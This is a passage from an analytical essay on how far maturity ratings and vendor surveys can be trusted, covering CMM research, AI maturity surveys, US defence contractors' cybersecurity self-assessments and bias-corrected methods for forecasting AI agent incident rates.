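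Some of the researchers had a stake in the answer. Goldenson worked at the SEI and co-wrote the 1999 review, the 2002 reliability study and an earlier survey of organisations that had used the CMM. In that survey, people from more mature organisations reported better quality, productivity and morale, but not a better ability to keep to budget. El Emam had helped to run the ISO/IEC 15504 trials. Their interest is a reason to check the work, and they made that possible for the Air Force data by printing every observation.

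Clark adjusted for some alternative explanations, as did Harter and colleagues. Krishnan and Kellner, in a study that El Emam and Goldenson describe, adjusted for product size and staff ability and still found fewer defects where more of the CMM's practices were in place. This partly answers Bach's complaint that the model ignored people.

In 2012 Michael Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues published a systematic review of 148 studies of software process improvement. About half of the studies compared results before and after a change, and the reviewers found that researchers had seldom considered confounding factors, meaning other influences that could have produced the same improvement. Before-and-after comparisons are especially vulnerable to these because new tools, staff and managers can arrive around the same time as the change.

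### Why agreement between studies counts for something

Defenders of the model can reply that studies with different weaknesses point in the same direction. Motorola's projects rated themselves, but outside assessors rated the organisation in the study of severe defects. That study covered one organisation, while the ISO/IEC 15504 trials covered 44. The trials relied on opinions about performance, and the Air Force data came from project accounts. A study of 15 projects at a single company found no strong evidence for the model, but even there every relationship ran in the expected direction.

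This is a good argument against the idea that one faulty method produced the whole pattern, but a weaker one against a shared bias, an error that skews several sources in the same direction. Nearly all the studies drew on organisations that had agreed to an assessment, and the same reluctance to publish failures affected all of them. More studies of the same kind wouldn't remove either problem.

The agreement is strongest for defects, weaker for effort, where the estimates differ widely, and weakest for schedules. As of 1999, El Emam and Goldenson knew of no study that had tested whether results become less variable as maturity rises, although the SEI had promised this in its own curves.

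### Evidence that came after adoption

The research provides moderate evidence that higher maturity was associated with fewer defects, and usually with less effort, in the organisations studied. Most of it appeared after companies had committed to the CMM. By 1997 they had carried out thousands of assessments and spent billions of dollars on improvements based on the model. The software researcher Capers Jones complained that the SEI had put the model into use without "any kind of serious evaluation or testing". El Emam and Goldenson accept that there was little evidence at the start, but point out that nobody can study a method in real companies until some of them try it.

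They also quote another researcher, James Herbsleb, who wrote that "management is the art of placing good bets" and that waiting for conclusive results can be a serious mistake. That is a fair defence of a company that tries new methods on its own projects and can drop them if they fail. The argument is weaker for a government that requires bidders to have a rating, because the companies it shuts out are harmed if the rating turns out to predict little.

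The evidence also applies only to the practices and assessment methods that researchers tested, not to every framework that has five levels with similar names. Few other frameworks have evidence of their own. According to a count that Alshareef and colleagues cited in 2025, only 12 of 409 articles on maturity models reported any validation. Other studies may have validated a few of the remaining models, and a model without a validation study could still be sound. But the evidence for the CMM, though patchy, is unusually good for a maturity model.

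## What an AI maturity score shows about risk

Researchers who tested the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) could compare its ratings with defects, costs and delivery dates, and trained assessors had produced many of those ratings. An AI maturity score usually comes from a questionnaire alone.

### McKinsey's AI Trust Maturity Survey

McKinsey's scores come from people with responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. Each respondent answers for a whole organisation. Comparing the latest results with McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* shows that the survey changed between its two rounds.

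| | 2025 round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | More than 750 leaders in 38 countries | About 500 organisations |
| Dimensions | Strategy; risk management; data and technology; operating model | Strategy; risk management; data and technology; governance; controls on AI agents |
| Average score | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Organisations reporting an AI incident | About 8% | About 8% |

An average of 2.0 means that organisations are typically still integrating measures such as risk indicators, data quality guidelines and incident response plans, but only about 36% of respondents were at Level 2 in 2025. Neither of McKinsey's articles includes the questions or explains how the firm combines the dimensions into one score.

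The rise of 0.3 is too large to be sampling noise. If individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two random samples of these sizes would rarely differ by more than 0.11. But McKinsey doesn't describe either sample as random, and several things besides better practice could have raised the average.

A change in the mix of countries could explain some of the reported increase. In 2025, Indian organisations averaged 2.5 and American ones 2.4. Suppose those two countries supplied 40% of the answers, so that everyone else averaged about 1.7. If their share then rose to 60% and no organisation changed, the average would rise to 2.15, which would account for half of the reported increase. Their share would have to double to 80% to produce the whole increase, so a change of countries probably isn't the full explanation. Shifts in industry or company size could also have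 contributed.

The new dimension, controls on agents, probably lowered the overall score. McKinsey reports that these controls lag behind, with only about 30% of organisations at Level 3 or above. If the firm weights the five dimensions equally and controls on agents averaged 1.9, the other four must have averaged 2.4. In that case, the like-for-like improvement is larger than 0.3. But "governance" also replaced "operating model", and readers can't tell whether the new questions are easier.

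Respondents' standards may also have changed. Someone who has spent a year trying to deploy agents may judge the same incident plan more harshly, which would hide an improvement. Nearly 60% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier in 2026, up from about 50%, possibly because they had learned how much they didn't know. Others may have learned from consultants what a Level 3 answer sounds like. McKinsey could separate these explanations by putting identical questions to the same organisations in both years and asking for documents.

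McKinsey also reports that organisations where somebody clearly owns responsible AI score 2.6, against 1.8 for those without a clear owner. Part of that gap may come from how the score is calculated, because governance is one of the five dimensions it averages. If organisations with a clear owner scored two points higher on governance and the same on the other four dimensions, their overall score would be 0.4 higher, which is half the gap.

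### Two models with published methods

McKinsey does not publish its scoring method, but two research teams have published theirs. In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) started from a voluntary framework for managing AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework groups its recommendations under four headings: Map (learn what the risks are), Measure, Manage and Govern. The team turned these recommendations into 60 statements under nine topics. A typical statement is that the company regularly evaluates and documents bias in its AI systems.

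An evaluator scores each activity one (low), two (medium) or three (high) on three criteria: how many of NIST's recommendations it covers, how robust it is (for example, whether it is regular, systematic and properly resourced) and how wide a range of people contribute to it.

| Total points | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The evaluator must also give evidence for each score and distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence that the company doesn't do something. That makes the scores easier to challenge than McKinsey's, but they are still hard to compare. Dotan and colleagues expect "vast variations" in how evaluators apply the guidelines, and they call the subjectivity "a feature, not a bug". They have a point if a company wants to discuss its own weaknesses, since the reasons then matter more than the number. But the subjectivity is a problem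 for an insurer comparing two companies, because a 3 from one evaluator and a 4 from another might describe the same practice.

The second model comes from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, which makes its results a vendor survey. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, collected answers from 1,000 top executives in February and March 2024 and left out companies with less than $499 million in revenue. They gave each company two scores out of 100:

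- The organisational score covers such things as governance, training and support from leaders. Each answer earns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the score is the average.
- The operational score covers safeguards on AI systems, such as tests for bias. A safeguard earns 100 points if it is fully in operation and nothing otherwise. Only safeguards against risks that the respondent has called relevant count.

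A company needs a score of at least 87.5 to reach the top level. Nine percent of companies reached it for organisation, 0.8% for operations, and none for both. Reuel and colleagues see a gap between planning and execution, but some of that gap probably comes from the scoring, because a company that is halfway through everything would get 50 for organisation and zero for operations.

The operational score also favours companies that name few risks. A company that names one relevant risk, for which the questionnaire lists four safeguards, scores 100 if it has all four running. A company that names five risks with 20 safeguards and runs 12 of them scores 60, although it has three times as many safeguards in place. Reuel and colleagues found that companies naming more risks tended to have lower operational scores. They suggest that more risks make the work harder, but this scoring rule could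 produce the same pattern.

AI maturity models give conflicting results. Reuel and colleagues put most organisations at the fourth of five levels of organisational maturity in early 2024, while McKinsey's 2025 average was the second of four. Some of that difference may come from surveying large companies and top executives, but a company's rating also depends on which questionnaire it fills in.

### From a score to a claim about risk

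Anyone who concludes from a high score that an organisation is less likely to cause harm with AI is relying on four premises:

1. The answers are accurate.
2. The score reflects what people at the organisation actually do.
3. What they do reduces harm.
4. The reduction lasts as AI systems change.

The conclusion depends on all four being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 41% chance of holding.

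#### The answers are accurate

The best test of this premise comes from cybersecurity, where the US Defense Department has checked some contractors' scores for themselves against its own scores for them. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements set by NIST. They grade themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and submit the result to the government. Under the department's method, these self-assessments receive a low confidence level, according to the consultancy ITG.

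Two contractors' self-assessments were wrong by 280 and 246 points on a 313-point scale. LOGZONE, which provides logistics services to the Navy, gave itself a perfect 110, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors examined the company in 2024 and scored it at −170 (the figure is from Summit 7's *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement*). DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026) describes the other contractor, MORSE Corp, which claimed 104 when its actual score was −142. Both companies paid to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, a law against cheating the government. LOGZONE's settlement included no admission of liability, according to Petronella Tech.

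These cases can't show how common such errors are. Summit 7 says perfect scores attracted the government's attention, so the assessors were looking where they expected to find trouble. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) was broader but still small. Its auditors selected 26 of 12,075 contractors, not at random, and assessed the security controls of nine. PubKGroup's *Findings of DoD Audit and Recommendations for Cyber Enforcement* lists some of the failings, including networks that nobody had scanned for weaknesses and serious weaknesses left unfixed. The contractors' agreements already required these protections.

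There is also evidence that many contractors grade themselves honestly. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, pays for a yearly survey of contractors. Their average self-assessed score was below zero in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Companies that always inflated their scores to satisfy the government would not have reported negative ones.

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* reports that 80% of organisations with the weakest compliance scores expected those scores to survive a review. Some may have been right, since an accurate low score should survive. But the same vendor's survey included a four-question test on recent rule changes, and contractors who were "very confident" that they understood the changes averaged 2.48, the same as those who were "somewhat confident".

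People who answer AI maturity surveys have less reason to exaggerate than a company bidding for Navy work, particularly if they answer anonymously, as they did for Reuel and colleagues. But the questions they answer are vaguer, and no inspection will follow. They may therefore exaggerate deliberately less often than bidders do, but honestly misjudge their organisation's maturity more often.

#### The score reflects what people do

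An executive can truthfully report that the company has an AI policy when few employees have read it. Dotan and colleagues cite an analysis of large companies' public disclosures for 2022, in which 76% reported making commitments on AI ethics, employing people to work on it or speaking publicly about it. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. Companies may do more than they disclose, but a survey mostly about commitments would have made these companies look far more mature than one that asked for an incident log.

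A maturity score can also understate a company's work on AI risk. One start-up told Dotan and colleagues that it worried about losing marks for having no written policies, although it was already working on AI ethics. They address this by reporting scores for the four NIST headings separately. A company that scores high on Govern and low on the rest may have written policies that nobody follows, while a small company may score low on Govern and higher on the rest.

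A single overall score hides differences between dimensions. If McKinsey weights its dimensions equally, an organisation that scores 3 on four of them and 0 on controls for agents, which can act without human approval, gets 2.4 overall, slightly better than average.

#### The practice reduces harm

Some safeguards work in an obvious way. For example, an agent without access to payroll records can't leak them. The link between higher CMM levels and fewer defects is also encouraging, though it concerned software engineering practices, not controls on AI.

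Dotan and colleagues deliberately rate a company's processes and leave out results, such as how fair its model is. They argue that fairness depends on context and that organisations need freedom to define it. They acknowledge that a company could therefore score highly and still do harm. Reuel and colleagues relate their scores to the risks companies named and the regulations those companies faced, neither of which measures harm.

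McKinsey asks the same organisations about maturity and incidents, so it could compare the two, but its article on the 2026 survey doesn't. The comparison would be rough, because only 40 of the 500 organisations (8%) reported an incident. If the less mature half had incidents twice as often as the more mature half, about 27 of the less mature organisations and 13 of the more mature ones would have reported one. That difference is just big enough to distinguish from chance, and a smaller one would probably be too small to detect.

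McKinsey reports that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI have higher maturity scores and are far more likely to get large profits from AI. It calls the spending "a key enabler of sustained value creation". But companies that can spend that much tend to be large, and large companies also have more money and staff for the AI projects themselves.

#### The detection problem

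Even a direct comparison of maturity scores with incident counts could mislead, because a well-run organisation may notice a larger share of its incidents.

| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Share noticed | 80% | 25% |
| **Reported incidents** | **8** | **5** |

The careful firm has half as many incidents as its careless rival but reports 60% more. It would report fewer, and so look better in a survey, only if good governance kept it to at most six incidents, less than a third of the rival's total.

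The same thing can happen within one firm over time. If the careless firm buys good monitoring and changes nothing else, its count of reported incidents rises from 5 to 16. If it then halves its actual incidents, the count falls to 8, still higher than when it started. A manager who judged the programme by that count would think it had failed.

Most surveys ask only whether an organisation had at least one incident, and the answers can be misleading. Suppose 10% of careful firms and 20% of careless firms have a single incident in a year, and careful firms notice 80% of their incidents while careless firms notice 25%. Then 8% of careful firms and 5% of careless firms report an incident.

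Differences in detection this large are plausible. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, by government assessors Henderson and Spence (2022), lists the ten security requirements that defence contractors most often failed to meet. Three concerned keeping and reviewing logs of network activity, and another was scanning for vulnerabilities. A company that fails these requirements is more likely to be attacked and less likely to detect the attack.

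If mature organisations notice a larger share of their incidents and still report fewer, the true difference must be even larger than the reported one, which strengthens the vendor's case. But governance can also make people report less. Suppose a company threatens to dismiss anyone who uses an unapproved AI tool, and employees respond by hiding their mistakes. If the company still has 20 incidents but now notices 10% of them instead of 25%, its count falls from 5 to 2, which would look like a 60% improvement.

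McKinsey's 2025 article claims that 22% of companies that had invested in responsible AI reported fewer AI incidents as a benefit. Readers can't tell how much of this reduction is real without knowing whether those companies noticed a larger or smaller share of their incidents than before. A company must also have had incidents before it can have fewer, and only about 8% of the organisations surveyed reported any. Some companies may have had incidents in earlier years, and some respondents may have compared the present with what they thought would have happened without the investment.

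The steady 8% is just as ambiguous. If 16% of organisations had an incident in 2025 and half of them noticed, 8% would report one. If better monitoring then raised the share that noticed to 80%, the same 8% would mean only 10% had an incident. If agents instead made incidents harder to spot and the share fell to 40%, the same 8% would mean 20% had one. Samples of this size could also miss a change of up to about three percentage points in the reported rate itself.

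Loss figures such as EY's have the same weakness, because a company that never traces a loss to AI won't report it as one.

An organisation can test how well it detects incidents by staging some and counting how many its staff notice. If they catch 16 out of 20, or 80%, then eight reported incidents suggest about ten actual ones. With only 20 tests, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the actual number could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 14. Real incidents may also be harder to spot than staged ones. Researchers comparing many organisations could instead count harms that outsiders discover, such as leaked records that turn up for sale, since these counts depend less on each organisation's own monitoring.

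#### The reduction lasts as AI changes

McKinsey added a dimension for agents to its maturity model in 2026, so an organisation could have earned a top score a year earlier without a separate assessment of how it controlled agents. That score might have fairly summarised how it handled chatbots.

Some general security practices also help a company prepare for agents, such as keeping an inventory of its software, limiting what each program can reach and rehearsing for emergencies. In the NCSC's view, good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026. This is supporting evidence, although it concerns attacks from outside.

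Some controls stop working when an AI system produces more than people can check. An employee who can check 200 items a day can review everything from a chatbot that drafts 200 documents a day. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, the same employee can check only 2% of them, but the company could still truthfully report that a human reviews its AI's work.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has raised a similar concern about security ratings. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Davies wants a more dynamic system that relies less on assessments at a single point in time. She also cited advanced AI threats as a reason that security remains critical. The Pentagon's certificates last three years, and several generations of AI models could be released in that time.

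### When contracts depend on the rating

Dotan and colleagues warn that their model is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They hope people will be less tempted to do so because the framework is voluntary. The Defense Department's experience shows what can happen when a rating is mandatory.

After the 2019 audit, the department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which makes a contractor's eligibility for work depend on its level. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), from Congress's audit office, describes who does the checking:

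| Level | Security requirements | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | 110 | The contractor or, for defence-related information, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | 134 | The government, every three years |

In October 2024 the department completed the rule that established the current programme, and in November 2025 it began writing its requirements into contracts. Over the same period, the average self-assessed score in CyberSheath's survey rose from −12 in 2024 to +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

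Part of that rise is probably real. Contractors had a strong reason to improve, and 63% now report using multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. But MeriTalk reports that the share of contractors confident in the accuracy of their scores fell from 94% in 2024 to 65% in 2026. Only 1% said they were fully ready for an assessment. These figures are far from conclusive, because CyberSheath profits when contractors doubt their scores and only 67% of its 302 respondents had submitted a score, but they are what one would expect if scores had risen faster than security.

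Higher stakes make a good score weaker evidence even if few companies lie. Suppose that before contracts depended on the rating, 80% of secure companies and 20% of insecure ones gave themselves a high score. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a high score raises the probability that a company is secure from 50% to 80%. Once contracts depend on the rating, companies study the questions, resolve doubtful answers in their own favor and perhaps move systems that would lower their score outside the part of the network being assessed. If 95% of secure companies and 70% of insecure ones now report a high score, the ratio drops to about 1.4, and a high score raises the probability from 50% to only 58%.

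Low scores become more informative, because only 5% of secure companies still report one, compared with 30% of insecure companies. A low score therefore cuts the probability that a company is secure from 50% to 14%. Buyers can keep using self-assessments to rule companies out long after the scores stop being much help in choosing among the rest.

#### What independent checks can repair

An outside assessor who reads documents and tests systems can catch false answers and can often tell whether staff follow their organization's policies. This helps support the first two premises but does little for the other two, because confirming that a safeguard exists doesn't show that it prevents harm or that it will still work on next year's AI.

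The assessors need checking as well. A 2025 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the department hadn't properly ensured that assessment firms met its conditions before authorising them, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). The auditors looked at 11 firms and found good documentation for ten of the 12 conditions, according to Mondaq's article of the same title. GAO also found that the department, which depends on some 200,000 companies, had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors.

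Cost has been the biggest obstacle. The law firm Troutman (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. In a notice of 13 July, the Pentagon suspended the phase that was due to introduce outside assessments on 10 November (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). Self-assessments remain compulsory, and government assessors still carry out some checks. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

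With fewer outside checks, the system relies more on punishing false scores after the fact. *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley, treats the LOGZONE case as a sign of growing scrutiny. But LOGZONE paid less than the upper estimate for certifying a small firm. A penalty of that size won't deter many companies if the chance of being caught is low, although they also risk losing their contracts. MORSE's $4.6 million settlement is a stronger deterrent.

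Random inspections would cost far less than certifying everyone and, unlike the LOGZONE and MORSE cases, would show how much contractors in general overrate themselves. If government assessors visited 200 contractors chosen by lottery, the average gap between the assessors' scores and the contractors' own would be a fair estimate of that overrating. Buyers could then adjust the scores of companies the assessors hadn't visited. The same approach would work for an AI maturity survey if a random subset of respondents agreed to show an assessor their incident logs, access controls and test results, though those with the most to hide would probably refuse.

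The Pentagon could also test whether its ratings predict harm by comparing its own assessors' scores with the certain types of cyber incidents that its contracts require companies to report. This comparison could be misleading because the best-rated companies may also be the best at noticing attacks. Breaches discovered by intelligence agencies or other outsiders would provide a fairer count.

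## How forecasters can discount and combine these sources

A forecaster's simplest option is to ignore vendor surveys. In the slides for their paper on cybercrime surveys, Florêncio and Herley conclude that readers should have "no faith in any of these estimates". The same argument applies to AI surveys, because nobody checks the answers or knows how the organisations that answered differ from the rest, and the sponsor often gains from a high number. If the error could be any size, the same figure would be about as likely whatever the truth was, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and it would deserve zero weight.

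The argument is strong for total losses, weaker for yes-or-no questions and weakest for changes within one stable series.

### When to ignore a figure altogether

Florêncio and Herley illustrate the problem with an imaginary survey of gambling winnings. Out of 230 million people, 0.1% won an average of $100 last week, so the true total is $23 million. Researchers contact 50,000 people, who happen to include twice as many gamblers as a representative sample would, and 5,000 reply. Gamblers are ten times as likely to reply as anyone else and exaggerate their winnings fivefold, and one of them claims to have won $1 million. The resulting estimate is about $48 billion, roughly 2,000 times the true total, and 95% of it comes from the $1 million claim.

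Now suppose the researchers had asked people only whether they won anything. About 100 of the 5,000, or 2%, would say yes. That is still 20 times the true share, because gamblers were so keen to reply. But the error is about a hundredth of the error in the money total, since neither the exaggeration nor the $1 million claim affects the share.

Loss totals deserve close to zero weight. Florêncio and Herley list published estimates of cybercrime's size that range from $560 million to about $1 trillion. They treat a mean more than three times the median as a sign that a few respondents account for most of the total.

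Losses are hard to measure even with a carefully designed survey. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveys a random sample of businesses for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Yet DSIT stopped publishing average costs in this edition because the costs are so unequal, and it advises against using the answers to estimate a national total. It now reports that the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0 and the 95th percentile was £4,000.

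Unchecked answers do less damage to a survey when the question is yes-or-no. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if 1% of people lie, the chance that a survey of 19,636 people contains no liar is about 1 in 10 to the power of 85. This matters when one lie can decide the result, but on a yes-or-no question, 1% of respondents can move the result by at most one percentage point. The slides make an exception for surveys of voting intentions because each person has only one vote.

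Unknown selection is a more serious problem, but readers can still put a limit on the bias it causes. Anyone who doubts that affected firms were 29 times as likely as other firms to answer Gravitee's survey has already set such a limit, and a figure with limited bias still provides some information.

The sponsor's interest also weakens the evidence without always removing it, even when the sponsor picks its own headline.

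Giving surveys zero weight also has a drawback, because a forecaster who ignores them all must still start from some number, and that number may come from half-remembered headlines about the same surveys.

### Five steps from a survey to a forecast

1. **State the quantity.** "AI agent risk" can't turn out to be right or wrong. The share of British firms with at least 250 employees that will confirm a security incident involving an AI agent in 2027 can.
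2. **Find a benchmark.** This is an official or audited figure for the same quantity, or for the closest thing that somebody has measured well.
3. **Estimate the bias.** Compare vendors' figures with the benchmark where both cover the same ground.
4. **Widen the uncertainty.** Nobody knows the bias exactly, so the range around the corrected figure has to be wider than the survey's margin of error.
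5. **Update.** Combine the corrected figure with what other evidence suggested beforehand.

### An official benchmark for breaches

The British survey is a good benchmark for ordinary security breaches. Ipsos carried it out between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone, and 2,112 businesses took part. DSIT reports that 43% had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. The margin of error is 2.6 percentage points, and the rate rises with size:

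| Employees | Share with a breach or attack |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 42% |
| 10–49 | 46% |
| 50–249 | 65% |
| 250 or more | 69% |

The survey also has weaknesses. It misses attacks that nobody detected, and DSIT suspects that firms with serious incidents may be less willing to take part. DSIT reports that Ipsos selected 60,011 businesses to reach its sample of 2,112. Not every selected business necessarily received a call, so the ratio isn't a response rate, but nonresponse could still be substantial. Unlike most vendor surveys, though, this one has an outside checker. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation examined it in *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026).

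A forecaster also has to choose the right figure from the survey. About half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing (fraudulent messages that try to trick staff). Leaving those businesses out cuts the share of businesses affected from 43% to 21%. Only 3% of businesses were victims of a cybercrime other than phishing. All three figures are sound, but the highest is about 14 times the lowest.

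Vendors' figures for breaches are mostly higher than the official survey's. Hiscox, an insurer, reports in *Cyber-attacks leave SMEs with hefty fines and uncertain futures* (2025) that 59% of firms with fewer than 250 employees had suffered an attack in the past year. Its online survey ran in July and August 2025 and covered seven countries, with 1,000 of its 5,750 respondents in Britain. *The big picture*, from the IT management software company ManageEngine, gives 77% for British organisations. *Cyber risk report*, from the business insurance seller Superscript, gives 51%. The ManageEngine and Superscript surveys may not cover quite the same months as the official one.

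#### An accidental experiment

Britain also has an older comparison, in which the government paid for both surveys. Until 2015 it commissioned a yearly online survey that any organisation could choose to answer. In the last one, PwC's *2015 Information Security Breaches Survey*, 90% of large organisations and 74% of small ones reported a breach. Only 256 of the 664 participants answered the question about breaches. PwC, a consultancy that sells security advice, warned readers to be careful about applying the results to other businesses.

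The government then switched to a random sample. The *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2016* (Klahr, Amili and colleagues, 2016), carried out between November 2015 and February 2016, found breaches at 24% of all businesses. The rate was 65% among large firms, 33% among firms with 10 to 49 employees and 17% among the smallest.

The next table compares the vendors' figures with official ones and gives each gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A share of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, and 27% has −1. This scale suits selection bias because multiplying the odds by a fixed number, as selection bias does, adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. A gap of 1.0 means that the survey's odds are 2.7 times the official odds.

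| Survey | What it measured | Survey's figure | Official figure | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superscript | Breach or data protection incident | 51% | 43% | 0.3 |
| ManageEngine | Cyber incident | 77% | 65% to 69% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Hiscox | Cyber-attack | 59% | 43% | 0.6 |
| PwC, large organisations | Security breach | 90% | 65% | 1.6 |
| PwC, small organisations | Security breach | 74% | 33% | 1.8 |
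| Hiscox | Ransomware attack | 27% | 1% | 3.6 |

The gap depends heavily on which official figure is used. ManageEngine surveyed executives and IT and security professionals, whom small firms rarely employ, so the table compares its result with the official rates for medium and large firms. Its gap would be 1.5 if the comparison used the 43% rate for all businesses. Hiscox's sample may also have a larger share of medium-sized firms than the economy does. If its firms were split equally among the three size classes below 250 employees, the matching official rate would be 51%, and its gap would shrink to 0.3.

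The PwC gaps reflect differences in wording as well as selection, and DSIT says the two series can't be compared directly. The official survey's results suggest that wording could have a large effect. *Cyber security breaches survey 2017* (Klahr, Shah and colleagues, 2017) reported that the rate for all businesses rose from 24% to 46% after the researchers added ransomware to the list of breaches and made other options more specific. Measured against the 2017 rates, PwC's gaps fall to 1.4 for large organisations and 1.0 for small ones. Since the government paid for both surveys, the gaps are also better evidence of the effects of self-selection and wording than of a sponsor's interest.

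Hiscox's ransomware result is much further from the official figure than any other result. Its odds are about 37 times the official odds, although the same respondents gave a fairly ordinary answer about attacks in general. The official 1% is rounded, but even a true value of 1.4% would leave a 26-fold difference. False answers distort estimates of rare events most, so a forecaster shouldn't apply a bias estimated from a broad question to a question about a rare, serious event.

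The same caution applies to Hiscox's figure for AI, which is that 57% of firms had suffered at least one attack because of an AI-related vulnerability. If that is a share of all respondents, about 97% of the firms that suffered any attack blamed AI for at least one. If it is a share of the firms that suffered an attack, the figure for all respondents is 34%. Hiscox's examples include deepfakes and AI-assisted deception by criminals, so a firm could count as a victim without using AI itself. DSIT found that only 31% of British businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it.

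DSIT's fieldwork ended in December 2025, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cybersecurity agency described the following autumn. Its 43% figure may therefore be too low as a forecast of breaches in 2027, but it is still a fair standard for judging surveys taken at the same time.

### Correcting for bias before averaging

Medical statisticians have a method for combining studies they suspect of bias. An ordinary meta-analysis averages the results of several studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones, so a large, badly biased study can dominate the average. Excluding every imperfect study avoids this but may leave almost nothing to average.

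Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, correct each study first and then combine them all. Their example concerns anti-D, a treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood that prevents a disease in babies they have later. They reanalysed eight studies, only one of which had assigned women to treatment at random. The method has four steps:

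1. Define the target question precisely, including the population and the outcome.
2. Describe an ideal version of each study, which asks that study's own question but carries it out perfectly.
3. Compare the real study with its ideal version. The differences cause internal bias.
4. Compare the ideal version with the target question. The differences cause external bias.

Suppose a forecaster wants to use Gravitee's 88% to estimate the share of large American and British firms with a confirmed AI agent incident. An ideal survey would put Gravitee's question to a random sample of those firms and get a truthful answer from all of them. If the 750 executives who answered work at firms with more incidents than others, the 88% has internal bias. It also has external bias, because even the ideal survey would count suspected incidents. Separating the two biases helps because a statistician can judge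 the first and a security specialist the second.

Assessors then estimate how far each bias probably moved the result, and how unsure they are. In simplified form, the correction is

corrected estimate = reported estimate − expected internal bias − expected external bias

corrected variance = sampling variance + variance of internal bias + variance of external bias

Each study's weight in the average is 1 divided by its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The full method also allows for unexplained differences between studies. Subtracting the expected bias shifts the estimate, and adding the variances widens the range. For anti-D, the correction moved the combined estimate about 10% further from "no effect" and almost tripled its variance, which makes the range about 1.7 times as wide.

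A simpler approach weights each study by quality without shifting its estimate. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best in which a randomised trial gets a weight of 1, a study based on a patient registry 0.5 and a series of individual cases 0.2. Turner and colleagues object that quality scores ignore the direction of bias. This objection is decisive for AI surveys. If three surveys report 88%, 65% and 47%, and all three are too high, no weighted average can fall below 47%.

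Turner and colleagues' method depends on the assessors' judgement, because research on bias rarely gives them the numbers they need. It also leaves out selective reporting, which Turner and colleagues say researchers should deal with beforehand. Their averaging formula treats the remaining errors in different studies as unrelated, so the combined range keeps shrinking as studies accumulate. Vendor surveys of AI incidents have many faults in common, so a forecaster needs a separate term for the error they share.

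### Combining three incident surveys

The three figures are Gravitee's 88% and the Cloud Security Alliance's 65% and 47%. Combining all 1,613 responses would give 71%, with a margin of error of about two points. That margin is far too small, since the surveys differ by up to 41 points.

On the log-odds scale, the three figures are 1.99, 0.62 and −0.12. Their average is 0.83, which converts back to 70%. Their standard deviation is 1.07, which divided by the square root of three gives a standard error of 0.62 for the average. The standard error reflects differences in wording and respondents as well as chance.

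Suppose next that the shared bias is 1.0 upward, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The comparison with official breach rates makes these assumptions reasonable, since every gap in that table except the one for ransomware lies within two standard deviations of 1.0. But those gaps concern ordinary breaches, and surveys about AI agents could be more or less accurate.

Subtracting 1.0 from 0.83 leaves −0.17, or 46%. The uncertainty is

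√(0.62² + 1.0²) = 1.18

so the 95% range runs from −0.17 − 2.31 to −0.17 + 2.31, which is about 8% to 89%.

More surveys of the same kind would barely narrow the range, because they would reduce only the 0.62 and not the 1.0. Even with an unlimited number of further surveys with the same average, the range would still be about 11% to 86%. Using all eight of the agent surveys compared earlier, instead of three, gives a centre of 38% and a range of 7% to 83%.

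The result depends heavily on the assumed bias. If undetected incidents cancel out the loose definitions and eager respondents, the expected bias is zero.

| Assumed upward bias | Standard deviation of the bias | Centre | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | 41% to 89% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 70% | 19% to 96% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 46% | 8% to 89% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 34% | 5% to 84% |

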